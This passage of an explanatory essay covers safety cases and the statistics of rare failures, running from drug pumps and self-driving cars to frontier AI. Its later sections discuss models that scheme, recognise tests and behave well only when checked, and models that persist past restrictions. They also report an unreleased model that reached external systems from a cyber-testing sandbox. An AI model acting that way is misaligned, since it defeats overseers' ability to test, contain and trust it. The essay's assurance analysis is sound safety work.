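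None of these methods measures severity. Extreme value theory can predict the size of a delivery error, but someone still has to work out what an error of that size does to a patient. Good-Turing estimates don't account even for size. The estimate is 4 in 10,000 whether four inputs each opened a different, rarely used language menu or each triggered a different emergency shutdown. The second case is more worrying because emergency code runs only when something has already gone wrong, so random programs seldom reach it and a mistake there can be fatal. The team should therefore find out which code the four inputs reached and write tests for the code around it.

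## What should happen when use brings a surprise?

The safety case for the invented drug pump describes the pump as it was when the assessors approved it. A year later, hospitals may use it in new places, with newer software, and in ways its designers never intended. Any of these changes can make an assumption false, even though the text of the case stays the same. Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, warn that a safety argument gives a false sense of safety when it no longer matches the system.

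### How evidence from before release loses force

The pump's case assumes that the bench resembles a general ward. Suppose a hospital lends some pumps to its ambulances, where cold thickens the fluid and the road shakes the air sensor. The record of 10,000 clean bench runs is still accurate, but the sideclaim linking those runs to use is now false for those pumps. Smaller changes can matter too. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman describes a self-driving car trained only on data from dry and wet days. On a damp road, the car may behave as if the road were completely dry.

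The case also has a sideclaim that the tested software is the software that ships, and the first update makes this false. Distributing updates is itself a hazard. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of the CrowdStrike crash, when a faulty update to security software disabled millions of computers.

People's behavior changes too. Since the engineers added a pressure sensor, the case has depended on a nurse checking the tube when the alarm sounds. If most alarms sound only because a patient has rolled onto the tube, nurses may start silencing them without looking. Bloomfield and Rushby note that guidance on human factors typically focuses on trained operators, while the public may use a system in "off-label or imaginative ways".

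A person in charge can also make up for gaps in the hazard list. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that industry standards focus on specifically identified hazards and assume that a human supervises the vehicle. A driver can still brake for a hazard nobody listed, but a driverless vehicle has to handle it alone.

A system can measure some of these changes as they happen. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) designed a Bayesian network for a self-parking car. The network uses observations of rain, fog, light and the road surface to estimate how likely the car's obstacle detector is to work properly at that moment. Confidence can therefore fall as fog thickens, but not in response to a condition that the designers left out of the network.

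### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a 2020 safety standard for autonomous products, requires developers to keep checking the safety case during use. They do this with safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds, each tied to a particular claim. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the claim may be false. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that the standard requires developers to collect these possible violations systematically and act on them.

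Indicators for the pump might look like this:

| Assumption in the case | Measurement during use | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals use the pump only on general wards | Pumps that record a temperature below 15°C | Any |
| Every pump runs the approved software | Pumps that report a different version | Any |
| A nurse checks the tube after a pressure alarm | Alarms silenced while the tube stays blocked | 5% of alarms |
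| A blocked tube stops the motor about once in 1,000 infusions | Motor stops in a month with 1,000 infusions | More than 3 |

Wagner and Carlan distinguish these indicators from evidence, which developers generally collect before an assessment to support a claim. They also separate lagging indicators, such as crashes and near misses, from leading ones, such as sensor faults, which may give warning before anyone is hurt. Lagging indicators usually belong to claims near the top of the argument and leading ones to claims further down.

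Choosing a threshold means balancing false alarms against missed problems. If the claim about motor stops is true, a hospital will see more than three stops by chance in about one month in 50. If the true rate is twice the claimed one, it will do so in only about one month in seven, so the problem could easily go unnoticed for half a year. Pooling data from 20 such hospitals, with an alarm at more than 30 stops, would reveal the doubling in the first month about 94% of the time, with slightly fewer false alarms.

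When an indicator crosses its threshold, the team has to find out why and correct either the system or the argument. Wagner and Carlan say the team may have to ground the whole fleet in the meantime. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) connect the indicators to the model behind the risk assessment, so that events in use also change the estimated risk. Their example is an aircraft that taxis by itself.

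### Counting surprises

Nobody can tie an indicator to a hazard they have not thought of, so such a hazard may show up only in a lagging indicator, such as unexplained injuries. The team should therefore also count surprises, meaning events missing from the hazard list, whether or not they hurt anyone. A known sensor fault that recurs ten times counts as ten failures but no surprises. A surge of harmless salt water from a kinked tube counts as a surprise if the list omitted it, even though the patient is fine.

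Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, shows why the difference matters. He imagines two worlds in which a self-driving car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. In one there are 100 kinds of surprise, and in the other there are 100,000. The developers drive a billion test miles in each and fix every problem they find:

| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
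|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises of the same kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises during the test | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds that appear during the test | Almost all | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | Far more than 1 million | 1.01 million |

The number of surprises is the same in both worlds, but fixing them barely reduces the risk in the second. The remaining kinds are each extremely rare, but together they account for 99% of the original risk.

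The developers can tell which world they are in by counting the kinds of surprise that occurred only once. There would be almost none in the first world and about 990 in the second. For the second world, the Good-Turing estimate is then 990 new surprises per billion miles, or one every 1.01 million miles, which matches Koopman's figure. A company that records only its total number of failures can't make this estimate.

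Koopman's numbers are invented, and in 2018 he put a question mark beside the idea that the real world has so many rare surprises. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) says only that such surprises could make it impossible to reach safety by driving, failing and fixing. In his later article he expects the real world to have this many rare surprises but gives no counts from a real fleet. Companies could test the idea by publishing how many of their surprises were of a kind they had seen before.

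He also doubts that fixes always work. He cites a report from March 2026 that a school district had tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's driverless cars to stop for school buses. New surprises also keep appearing, some of them involving ordinary things. For example, a person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign looks much like a road worker holding a portable one, but a car should drive on after stopping at the first and wait at the second.

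### Updating confidence with subjective logic

Indicators produce a stream of results, and an assessor may want to know how each one affects confidence in a claim. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, use a theory that, like Dempster-Shafer theory, lets the assessor leave some belief uncommitted. An opinion about a claim has four parts:

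- Belief is the support for the claim being true.
- Disbelief is the support for its being false.
- Uncertainty is the part not committed either way. These first three add up to 1.
- The base rate is the probability the assessor would give the claim without any evidence, often 0.5.

If *r* observations support the claim and *s* count against it, then

belief = r / (r + s + W)

disbelief = s / (r + s + W)

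uncertainty = W / (r + s + W)

The prior weight *W*, usually 2, controls how quickly evidence reduces uncertainty. After 98 successes and no failures, belief is 98/100, or 0.98, disbelief is 0, and uncertainty is 2/100, or 0.02. To get a single probability, the assessor multiplies the uncertainty by the base rate and adds the result to the belief:

0.98 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.99

This is the same answer as the (n + 1)/(n + 2) formula gives after 98 successes.

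The update then takes place in three steps:

1. The monitor collects a fixed number of new observations, called a window, and turns them into an opinion about whether the indicator is within its threshold.
2. The method combines this opinion with the existing opinion about the claim. This works like adding the new observations to the old ones, so uncertainty falls.
3. If the window contains violations, the method moves some of the belief to disbelief and leaves uncertainty unchanged. The more disbelief the window produces, the more belief it moves.

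Suppose the next window has ten observations. If all ten are successes, belief in the claim rises only from 0.980 to 0.982. If one is a violation, disbelief in the window is 1/12, and adding up the observations alone would lower belief in the claim to 0.973. If the penalty then moves a twelfth of that belief to disbelief, belief ends at 0.89. It would take 49 windows without a violation to bring it back to 0.98.

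Herd and Heinemann chose this imbalance deliberately and acknowledge that the rule is not Bayesian. They want a violation to prompt quick action, and they regard the absence of violations as weak evidence. This is reasonable for an alarm. But the result is no longer the probability that the claim is true, so an assessor shouldn't use it in calculations that require that probability.

They tried the method in a driving simulator, on software that detects traffic cones around roadworks. Before the trial, the detector had found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gave a belief of about 0.956 in the claim about its performance. They added uncertainty to allow for doubts about the data. During the trial, each window had ten frames. A frame counted as a violation if the detector missed at least half of the cones within a set distance.

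In one scene the detector missed several cones, probably because other cones hid them, and belief in the claim dropped and then slowly recovered. In a stretch without violations, belief rose and uncertainty fell. A short night-time drive left more uncertainty because it produced few observations. The rule behaved as intended, but the trial did not test whether accidents are more common when belief is lower. The simulator also provided the position of every cone, which a car on a real road doesn't have, so the car's monitor needs some other way to recognise a miss.

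The starting figure of 95.7% is the share of cones the detector found, not the confidence that it is good enough. That confidence depends on the share it is required to find. The counts give more than 90% confidence that it finds at least 95% of cones, but make it very unlikely that it finds at least 97%. The method also assumes that windows are independent, though successive windows may show much the same scene. Herd and Heinemann plan to address this in later work.

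### What one serious surprise should change

Suppose hospitals have completed 50,000 infusions when a nurse straightens a kinked tube on an older pump without the pressure sensor, and the surge nearly kills a patient. The team should not count this as one violation among thousands of successes, because those successes came from checks of hourly totals, which cannot reveal a surge. For this hazard, *r* and *s* were both 0 before the accident, so uncertainty was 1, not 0.02. The team should also look for other claims that depended on the same checks and return belief in those claims to uncertainty.

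The surge also proves that the hazard list was incomplete, so belief in the sideclaim that the list was complete should fall to zero at once. The claim that the pump is safe is then unsupported until the team has dealt with the surge.

The estimated rate of surprises changes less. The first surprise in 50,000 infusions raises the 95% upper bound from about 1 in 17,000 to about 1 in 10,500. But if the case had allowed for only one surprise in a million infusions, there was a 5% chance of seeing one so soon, so the allowance was probably too small.

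Herd and Heinemann suggest that operators might wait until a drop in confidence has lasted for some time before acting, to avoid switching back and forth. That makes sense for a detector that occasionally misses cones. But after a serious surprise, the manufacturer should restrict or stop use first and recalculate confidence afterwards.

### Gradual release

A manufacturer can limit the number of people exposed to a surprise by starting with a small deployment. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) gives a method for working out how quickly it can then expand. The method uses the conservative updating described earlier to calculate a confidence horizon, the amount of further operation that the record so far can support.

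Suppose the assessor is 92% sure that a vehicle has no dangerous design fault, and the operator wants 95% confidence that its design will cause no accident. The horizon is then five times the operation completed so far, so a fleet of constant size can run for another ten months after two safe months.

If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, the fleet's total operation grows with the square of time, so reaching six times the present total takes √6, or 2.45, times as long as reaching the present total did. After one safe year, the horizon is therefore 1.45 years, instead of the five years for a fleet of constant size. In one of their examples, five vehicles run for two years before a factory starts adding ten a month, and the horizon drops to ten months. If the factory adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon never falls below about 15 months.

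For cars on public roads, they use a weaker starting belief and apply it only to an early test period. The assessor is 80% sure that the accident rate is no worse than one in 100 million kilometres, and the operator accepts a 10% chance of an accident. Under these assumptions, the next period can include up to three times as much driving as the cars have already completed without an accident. The operator can run one car for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine cars for a month. After these 13 car-months without an accident, the nine cars can continue for another 4.3 months.

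Gradual release limits how many cars are on the road when an accident happens, but it doesn't make a bad car safe. There is still a 20% chance that the accident rate is worse than claimed, and if it is, an accident may come at any stage. The method also relies on the cars and their use staying the same. A summer without accidents is weak evidence of safety in winter, and a single test car cannot sample every region where the fleet will drive. After an update, the operator has to show that the new version is at least as safe before counting the old record. One accident removes all the calculated confidence, so the method suits early use and not a large fleet that will eventually have some accidents even if it is safe enough.

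According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), Bishop and his colleagues consider gradual release inevitable, because any claim of extreme safety has a real chance of being wrong. In *SCSC Talk* (2022), Koopman objects that using accident-free testing to justify more testing exposes other road users to undue risk, as does releasing updates in phases. He would base each expansion on the safety case instead.

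The two positions are closer than they look. Bishop and colleagues require a justified belief in safety before the first drive, which has to come from something like a safety case. Their calculation gives the risk at each stage, but it cannot show that a 10% chance of an accident is fair to pedestrians who never agreed to take part. Wagner and Carlan give developers a useful warning not to accept low quality at launch on the grounds that later updates will fix the bugs.

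### Limiting the harm from failures nobody foresaw

Bloomfield and Rushby want assurance to cover safety and also resilience, which is the chance of recovery before and after a situation gets out of control. A team that cannot list every failure can still try to limit the harm any failure can do. The pump's team could claim that, whatever goes wrong, the patient receives no more than the contents of one syringe, and have hospitals fill the syringe with an amount that an adult would survive. The team can support this claim without knowing what might go wrong.

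Software can have similar limits. Koopman recommends a design in which a complicated program drives the vehicle, while a simpler one checks that the vehicle stays within a safe region and takes over if it doesn't. Only the checker has to meet the highest safety requirements. But whoever defines the safe region may leave out a hazard too. Campean, Kabir and colleagues wrote in *Towards a Resilience Assurance Model for Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2021) that engineers had made much more progress in modelling the safety of autonomous systems than their resilience.

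Robotaxi companies rely on people for some of this resilience. When a car can't determine what to do, it contacts a remote assistant. Koopman says this works only if the car can detect when it needs help, the assistant understands the scene, there is enough time and control to resolve the problem, and the assistant rarely makes a dangerous mistake. He considers detecting the need for help far from solved, because machine learning models tend to be overconfident in situations missing from their training data.

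A surprise can also affect every car at once. In *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Koopman considers a power cut that turns off all of a city's traffic lights. If 98% of 1,000 cars cope, the other 20 are in trouble at the same time and may all need an assistant. A trial with ten cars would probably have shown no problem.

### When the first failure is catastrophic or nobody notices it

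Gradual release works best when early failures are small and visible. It offers little protection if a single unit can cause the whole disaster. A company can start with one reactor instead of ten, but that reactor's first failure could contaminate a city before anyone can learn from it. Resilience can still help if it limits the damage during the failure. A containment building might do this, but a plan to diagnose the fault and issue an update would not.

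An unnoticed failure is worse in one respect, because it is mistaken for evidence of safety. Suppose the pump's surge kills one patient in every 5,000 infusions, and staff attribute 95% of these deaths to the patient's illness. The manufacturer releases the pump in stages of 1,000, 3,000, 9,000 and 27,000 infusions. By the end, the surge has killed eight patients on average, but there is a 67% chance that nobody has connected any death with the pump. In that case, the manufacturer would count 40,000 safe infusions. With a horizon of three times past use, it could approve another 120,000, in which the surge would kill about 24 more patients.

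Hospital death rates might not reveal the problem either. If 1% of these patients would have died anyway, the 40,000 infusions would include about 400 other deaths, and that number could easily vary by 20 through chance. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* offers a partial remedy, which Herd and Heinemann describe as additional monitors that challenge confidence in the indicators themselves. The pump's manufacturer could have investigators examine a random sample of deaths, including those that staff put down to illness, and could fit some pumps with sensors that record the flow every few seconds.

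## Do these methods work for frontier AI?

Since 2024, researchers and companies have tried to adapt safety cases to frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The rules for building an argument still apply, but the evidence is much weaker. The engineers of a drug pump chose its parts and know what each one is for, whereas the developers of a frontier AI system train it on huge amounts of data and then have to test it to find out what it can do.

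A developer can argue that its model lacks the ability to cause a certain harm, that it has the ability but safeguards prevent the harm, or that it has the ability but will not use it. The first, called an inability argument, is the simplest to support with tests.

### A case that a model cannot help attackers

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to an inability argument about cyberattacks, using a template by Goemans and colleagues. The argument's top claim is that deploying the model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. Its two subclaims are that the model would not make conventional attackers more capable, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of novel attacks.

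They calculated confidence for a small fragment of the case with seven parts. To be 95% confident in the fragment, an assessor would need about 99.3% confidence in every part. Assurance 2.0's two older rules give almost the same result:

product of confidences: 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.952

sum of doubts: 1 − 7 × 0.007 = 0.951

A complete case has many more parts. If it had 70, 99.3% confidence in each part would give only 61% confidence in the whole case by the product rule. Reaching 95% for the whole case would require about 99.93% confidence in each part.

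Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone can reach 99.3% confidence in a claim that is a forecast, such as whether executives would really take a model offline at great cost to the company. They caution that the figure applies to arguments in which every claim must hold. Independent lines of evidence for the same claim would help, since two at 92% each give 99.4%. But the steps for withdrawing a dangerous model must all work, and confidence in the full sequence was still only 21.8% under Bloomfield and Rushby's newer rules.

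A developer could also make a weaker claim, for example that the chance of misuse causing more than a stated amount of damage is at most 1%. An assessor might be more confident in this than in a claim of no risk, but someone then has to justify the 1%, which requires the statistics of rare failures.

### Fifty instances of one model as an expert panel

To get probabilities for individual parts, Barrett and colleagues tried a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, then revise them after seeing a summary of everyone's answers. Their experts were 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model. They assigned the instances 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or regulatory analyst, and used a setting that makes answers more varied.

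Each instance gave a probability that an event would happen. If the standard deviation of the answers was below 10 percentage points, the panel stopped. Otherwise the instances received a summary and answered again, for up to five rounds. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to instances whose answers changed least between rounds, whether or not those answers were accurate.

Barrett and colleagues checked the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The questions appeared after 1 December 2023 and the model's training data ended in October 2023, so it could not have learned the answers. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events they call 70% likely happen. The panel was better calibrated than the website's users, although the users could sometimes draw on more than six months of later news.

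Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. If 35 of the 100 events happened, someone who answered 35% every time would be perfectly calibrated but would not distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. The panel did tend to avoid high and low probabilities. It was wrong more often when its members disagreed more, though this pattern narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

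The panel then estimated how likely eight defeaters in the cyber case were to hold:

| Defeater | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Attackers' data makes the evaluation unreliable | 73% |
| Cyber risks grow faster than monitoring can follow | 71% |
| Serious attacks stay undisclosed | 69% |
| Combined test scores hide real abilities | 68% |
| Developers have reasons not to shut a model down | 67% |
| Evaluators under pressure choose biased tasks | 66% |
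| Developers cannot see how others enhance the model | 62% |
| Models scheme and get past fine-tuning | 19% |

The first doubt alone has a 73% chance of holding, so the chance that none of them holds is at most 27%, however the doubts are related. No assessor could accept the case on these figures. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to remove or reduce most of these doubts with further work.

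Seven of the eight estimates lie within 11 points of one another, so they are little help in deciding which doubt to investigate first. Barrett and colleagues ran the panel ten times and found that each estimate typically varied by 4 to 7 points. The panel's answers are therefore repeatable, but 50 instances of one model have the same training and can all make the same mistake.

The 19% for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, is especially hard to trust. The testing organisation Apollo Research demonstrated in 2024 that frontier models could scheme in controlled settings, according to its *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026). GPT-4o-mini's training data ended before that work existed. GPT-4o-mini is now several generations old, and a newer model might forecast better. But a developer would still have to check the newer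 model on questions like these, which is hard because few doubts about a safety case have answers that can be looked up a year later.

### Attacks that nobody has invented

Assurance 2.0 allows a team to accept a residual doubt only after estimating how likely it is and how much harm it could do. The team must make both estimates before release, but has little basis for either when the doubt concerns a kind of attack that nobody has invented. It may learn how much harm such an attack does only when someone carries it out.

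The cyber case is meant to avoid this problem by putting a limit on the damage. Its two claims are that the developer would take the model offline within seven days of someone detecting a new kind of attack, and that the attack would do no more than $1 billion of damage in that time. The evidence for the second claim is that no earlier attack of a new kind did more damage than that in the seven days after its detection.

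The useful claim therefore depends on a sideclaim that AI-assisted attacks will resemble earlier ones, which a reviewer would doubt. Even if they did, 100 earlier attacks without such a loss would only put the chance of one in the next attack below about 3%, by the rule of three. The seven days also start at detection, so the historical claim leaves out any damage an attack did before then.

Barrett and colleagues think the doubt about detection would probably remain, because attackers try to stay hidden and have sometimes exploited weaknesses for long periods. To show how the method continues, they suppose that the remaining doubt is minor and concerns only how quickly monitoring detects an attack. But the claim is that monitoring detects every novel attack *within one day*, so a doubt about speed bears directly on whether the claim is true, and a real team could not so easily treat it as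 minor.

They also tentatively suggest that Bloomfield and Rushby's three sources of residual doubt are not enough for advanced AI. They add a fourth, contextual doubt, which comes from outside factors that strongly affect safety but that the developer cannot control. Several questions in their checklist of defeaters fit this description: whether attackers might have undisclosed tools, whether people will use the model for purposes its developers never considered, and whether a failure could spread through connected infrastructure.

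An assessor should not simply add contextual doubt to the other three. If attackers become more skilled, either a sideclaim about their skill is false or the case never had one, and the sum of those three already allows for both. The category is more useful as a list of doubts to monitor. The developer cannot remove them, but it can attach an indicator to each, such as the first public report of an attack that the case assumed was impossible.

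### Why clean tests count for less

The bounds from failure-free testing hold only if the tests resemble real use, an oracle recognises failures, and the system stays the same. One infusion is a natural unit of use for a pump, but the unit for a language model might be a one-line question or a task that takes days.

Suppose 3,000 short tests produce no failure, which gives an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 per request. If a long task has 500 steps and each is as risky as that bound allows, the chance of at least one failure is

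1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ = 39%

The later steps may also be riskier than the earlier ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, raised a similar concern in November 2026. It argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations, and called for tests that follow a conversation as it develops.

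A developer could measure how people use its current model and build tests with the same mix of uses, but that mix will change when the next model can do more. Some users also look for failures on purpose. Suppose one request in ten million gets a harmful answer, and the model receives ten million requests a day. Random use would produce about one failure a day. If someone finds such a request and a thousand people repeat it the next day, the failure rate is a thousand times higher, although the model has not changed. Random testing can support a claim about accidents in ordinary use, but it provides little evidence of how much harm determined attackers can do.

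Oracles are also a problem, because one that checks a long task one step at a time would pass a task whose steps are harmful only in combination. OpenAI found that every step of a long task can look acceptable while the steps together lead to an outcome nobody would approve.

In an inability argument, poor testing makes the model look safer. Suppose a model without a dangerous ability always fails the test tasks, and a model with it fails 40% of the time because the testers gave it bad instructions or too little time. The ratio in Good's measure is 1 divided by 0.4, or 2.5, so a failed test is only modest evidence of inability. Running more tasks won't help much if they all have the same bad instructions. In an example from Barrett and colleagues' checklist, a team realises that it chose a particularly difficult task to stand in for the real one, and replaces it with an easier one.

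Developers also replace their models often, and each time they have to argue that the new model is at least as safe as the old one before they can count the old one's record as evidence.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows how that argument can go wrong. During limited internal use, a model that could work on its own for very long periods failed in ways that the existing pre-release tests had not captured. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying, so tests on the earlier models could not have shown what would happen when a model persisted.

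### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave well in a test because it recognises the test. If so, the result shows how it behaves when it thinks someone is checking. Suppose a model behaves well in every test it recognises, and it recognises a fraction *r* of them. After *n* tests without a failure, the rule of three becomes

p ≤ 3 / (n × (1 − r))

With 10,000 tests and *r* = 0.9, the upper bound on the failure rate outside testing rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000. If the model recognises every test, there is no bound, however many tests it passes. Salako and Zhao's warning about tests that all pass for the same reason applies to this case.

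Recognition can also make a safety measure look effective when it has done nothing. Apollo Research and OpenAI worked together in 2025 to study how well OpenAI's training techniques reduce scheming. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model schemes in 10% of tests before such training and 2% afterwards. If it recognised 20% of the tests before and 84% afterwards, and schemed only when it did not recognise them, the rates in the unrecognised tests are

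before: 0.10 / 0.80 = 12.5%

after: 0.02 / 0.16 = 12.5%

The training has only taught the model to recognise tests. A developer that reports a fall in scheming should therefore also report how often the model recognised the tests before and after training.

Measuring *r* is difficult. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers can count how often that reasoning mentions a test. But a model might recognise a test without writing that down, so the count is a minimum. A falling count could mean that the tests have become more realistic or that the model has stopped mentioning its suspicions.

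OpenAI advises developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set specific "blocking thresholds", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This is sensible, but a threshold based on what the model writes misses any recognition it doesn't write down. Tests based on real tasks are harder to recognise. Records from actual use avoid the problem, but collecting them exposes people to any failures.

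Apollo Research is concerned with models that try to undermine their own developers. It wants developers to be able to support four claims before they continue building frontier models:

- Training did not give the model a reason to undermine its developers.
- Strong evaluations suggest that it has no tendency to do so.
- It never attempted this while the developer was using it internally.
- The developer would detect reasoning aimed at doing so.

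The four claims are not independent. If the developer could not detect such reasoning, the evaluations and the internal record might look clean whether or not it occurred. Suppose the evaluations and the internal record each leave 10% doubt. An assessor who treats them as independent would have 99% confidence in the two combined. But if both depend on detection working, and the assessor is only 80% sure that it does, the result falls to 0.99 × 0.80, or about 79%. Better evidence about detection would therefore add more confidence than another round of evaluations. The first claim is valuable because people can check the training process without relying on the model's behaviour in a test.

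### A test environment that was not isolated

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. Developers run such tests in a sandbox, a closed environment that is supposed to prevent access to external systems.

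In a safety case, "the test environment is isolated" would be a sideclaim or an assumption. It is easy to leave out, because reviewers tend to look at what the model did in the tests rather than where they ran. If the case omits it, the calculation treats it as certain. If it is false, testing can harm outsiders before anyone has decided whether to release the model, so the developer needs a safety argument that covers the tests as well as the release.

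Years of tests without an escape are evidence of isolation only if a model, or a person acting as an attacker, has seriously tried to get out. If earlier models stopped whenever they met a restriction, they would have stayed inside a weak sandbox as reliably as inside a strong one, and Good's measure for that record would be 0.

OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, while it strengthened its safeguards. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company says the incident showed that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. It now organises its protections in four layers, so that if one fails, others can limit the harm.

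The benefit depends on whether the layers fail independently. Suppose each of the four layers fails in 10% of serious attempts. If the failures are independent, all four layers fail together in 1 attempt in 10,000. But if a single weakness defeats all of them in 2% of attempts, the combined failure rate is at least 2%, or 200 times the independent rate. A developer should look for what the layers share, such as the same software, the same staff or the same assumption about what the model can do.

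California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that he alleges in the suit that the breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". As with Koopman's self-driving cars, we cannot tell from the number of incidents alone how many kinds of failure remain.

### How developers allow for failures they have not seen

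OpenAI acknowledges in its report on long tasks that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour. It therefore starts with limited access, monitors the model closely and keeps the ability to pause it or return to an earlier version. After the unexpected failures, the company paused access, built new tests from what it had observed, and strengthened the model and its safeguards. When it replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be of low severity.

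This is a reasonable way to handle a surprise, but it mainly provides evidence about failures that have already happened. A model can pass every test built from past incidents and still fail in a new way. OpenAI also says it had seen no serious evasion of its safeguards in the several weeks since restoring access. An observer who knew only that four weeks had passed without serious evasion would, by the formula for a run without failure, have an even chance of seeing four more.

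The report acknowledges that there may be unseen failures, and the company's procedures allow for them, but the report does not estimate how likely they are. Making up a figure would not help. OpenAI could instead publish how much the restored model has been used, how many failures its tests have missed in the past, and how many of those were of a new kind. Outsiders could then make their own estimates and see whether new kinds of failure were becoming rarer.

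OpenAI has also agreed to let outsiders look for failures. According to ITPro, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which study or evaluate AI models. They will get access to some of the same internal resources as OpenAI's researchers, which the company says will help them "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". Barrett and colleagues mention a precedent from missile defence, where outside reviewers found that a system was at risk of accidental launch. Someone involved credited the reviewers' different mindset, including their lack of a strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

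If several evaluators examined the same model for the same kinds of failure, the overlap in their findings would help to estimate how many failures they had all missed. But OpenAI has given four evaluators different jobs. For example, Apollo will look for covert behaviour, while Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own evaluations. This checks for more kinds of failure but makes the overlap hard to interpret, because two evaluators may find different problems only as a result of looking for different things.

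### Safety cases as a company rule

In late September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines that make safety cases a goal for training as well as for release. OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which the company calls an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that making these cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

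By November, OpenAI was saying that every research job in which AI agents generate output must be linked to an approved safety case, as Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs*. This requirement could stop people from starting risky work that nobody has reviewed. How much confidence it justifies depends on what the cases contain and who approves them, since a two-page form and a full argument with sideclaims, defeaters and residual doubts could both be called safety cases.

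The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and, as The Indian Express notes, do not apply to internal or external deployment. OpenAI therefore still has to connect the training case to whatever argument supports later use. An assumption that holds during training, such as the absence of live internet access, may be false as soon as employees start using the model for their work.

### Three criticisms from 2026

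Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write from the safety engineering tradition in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They think most safety cases for frontier AI use that field's term without following enough of its practice. They mainly object that developers build a model first and then argue that it is safe to release because tests have found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made decisions throughout its development that reduced the chance of harm. Testing it by firing birds into it is only one part of the argument for its safety. The three authors want a frontier AI safety case to start with a list of hazards before training and continue until the developer retires the model.

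They also object to making a separate safety case for each stage, since decisions at one stage affect the others. OpenAI's guidelines cover only training, and a case limited to that stage has this weakness as much as one limited to release.

They point out that the cyber template, one of their examples, supports the claim "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" with evidence instead of an argument. Barrett and colleagues' expanded version partly answers this objection by breaking the claim down into steps about detection, withdrawal and damage. Their low confidence in those steps suggests that the original layout made a serious weakness hard to see.

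The comparison with aircraft has a limit. An engine designer can usually predict what a thicker blade will do, but a developer who removes dangerous chemistry from the training data, one of the measures Feakins and colleagues have in mind, must still test whether the model has learned it some other way. Evidence from development is still useful, because a record of what went into the training data and a test of what the model can do are likely to fail for different reasons. Together they leave much less doubt than either would alone.

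In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, written for the AI Futures Project, Westover (2026) makes a more basic objection, that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model is safe if it is capable enough to be dangerous. Westover is responding to some people in the industry who want companies to halt development whenever outside auditors find a safety case unconvincing. Under that policy, Westover argues, auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgments while under heavy pressure to let work continue, and companies would carry on much as before with the auditors' approval.

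This objection has less force against inability arguments, because a model that plainly cannot do something is much easier to assess. Such arguments will become less useful as models improve. According to an eWeek headline in August 2026, OpenAI's models had already reached the company's "critical" threshold for cyber capability. Once a model has a dangerous ability, the developer has to argue that the model will not use it or that safeguards will hold, and both claims are harder to test.

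Westover also argues that blocking dangerous releases may come too late, and that a company can cause harm without releasing anything, for instance if thieves steal its research. Safety cases for training runs would answer part of this, but not the point about pressure. An auditor with the power to reject a case needs an agreed standard for doing so, and Barrett and colleagues found no standard guidelines for assessing confidence in frontier AI cases.

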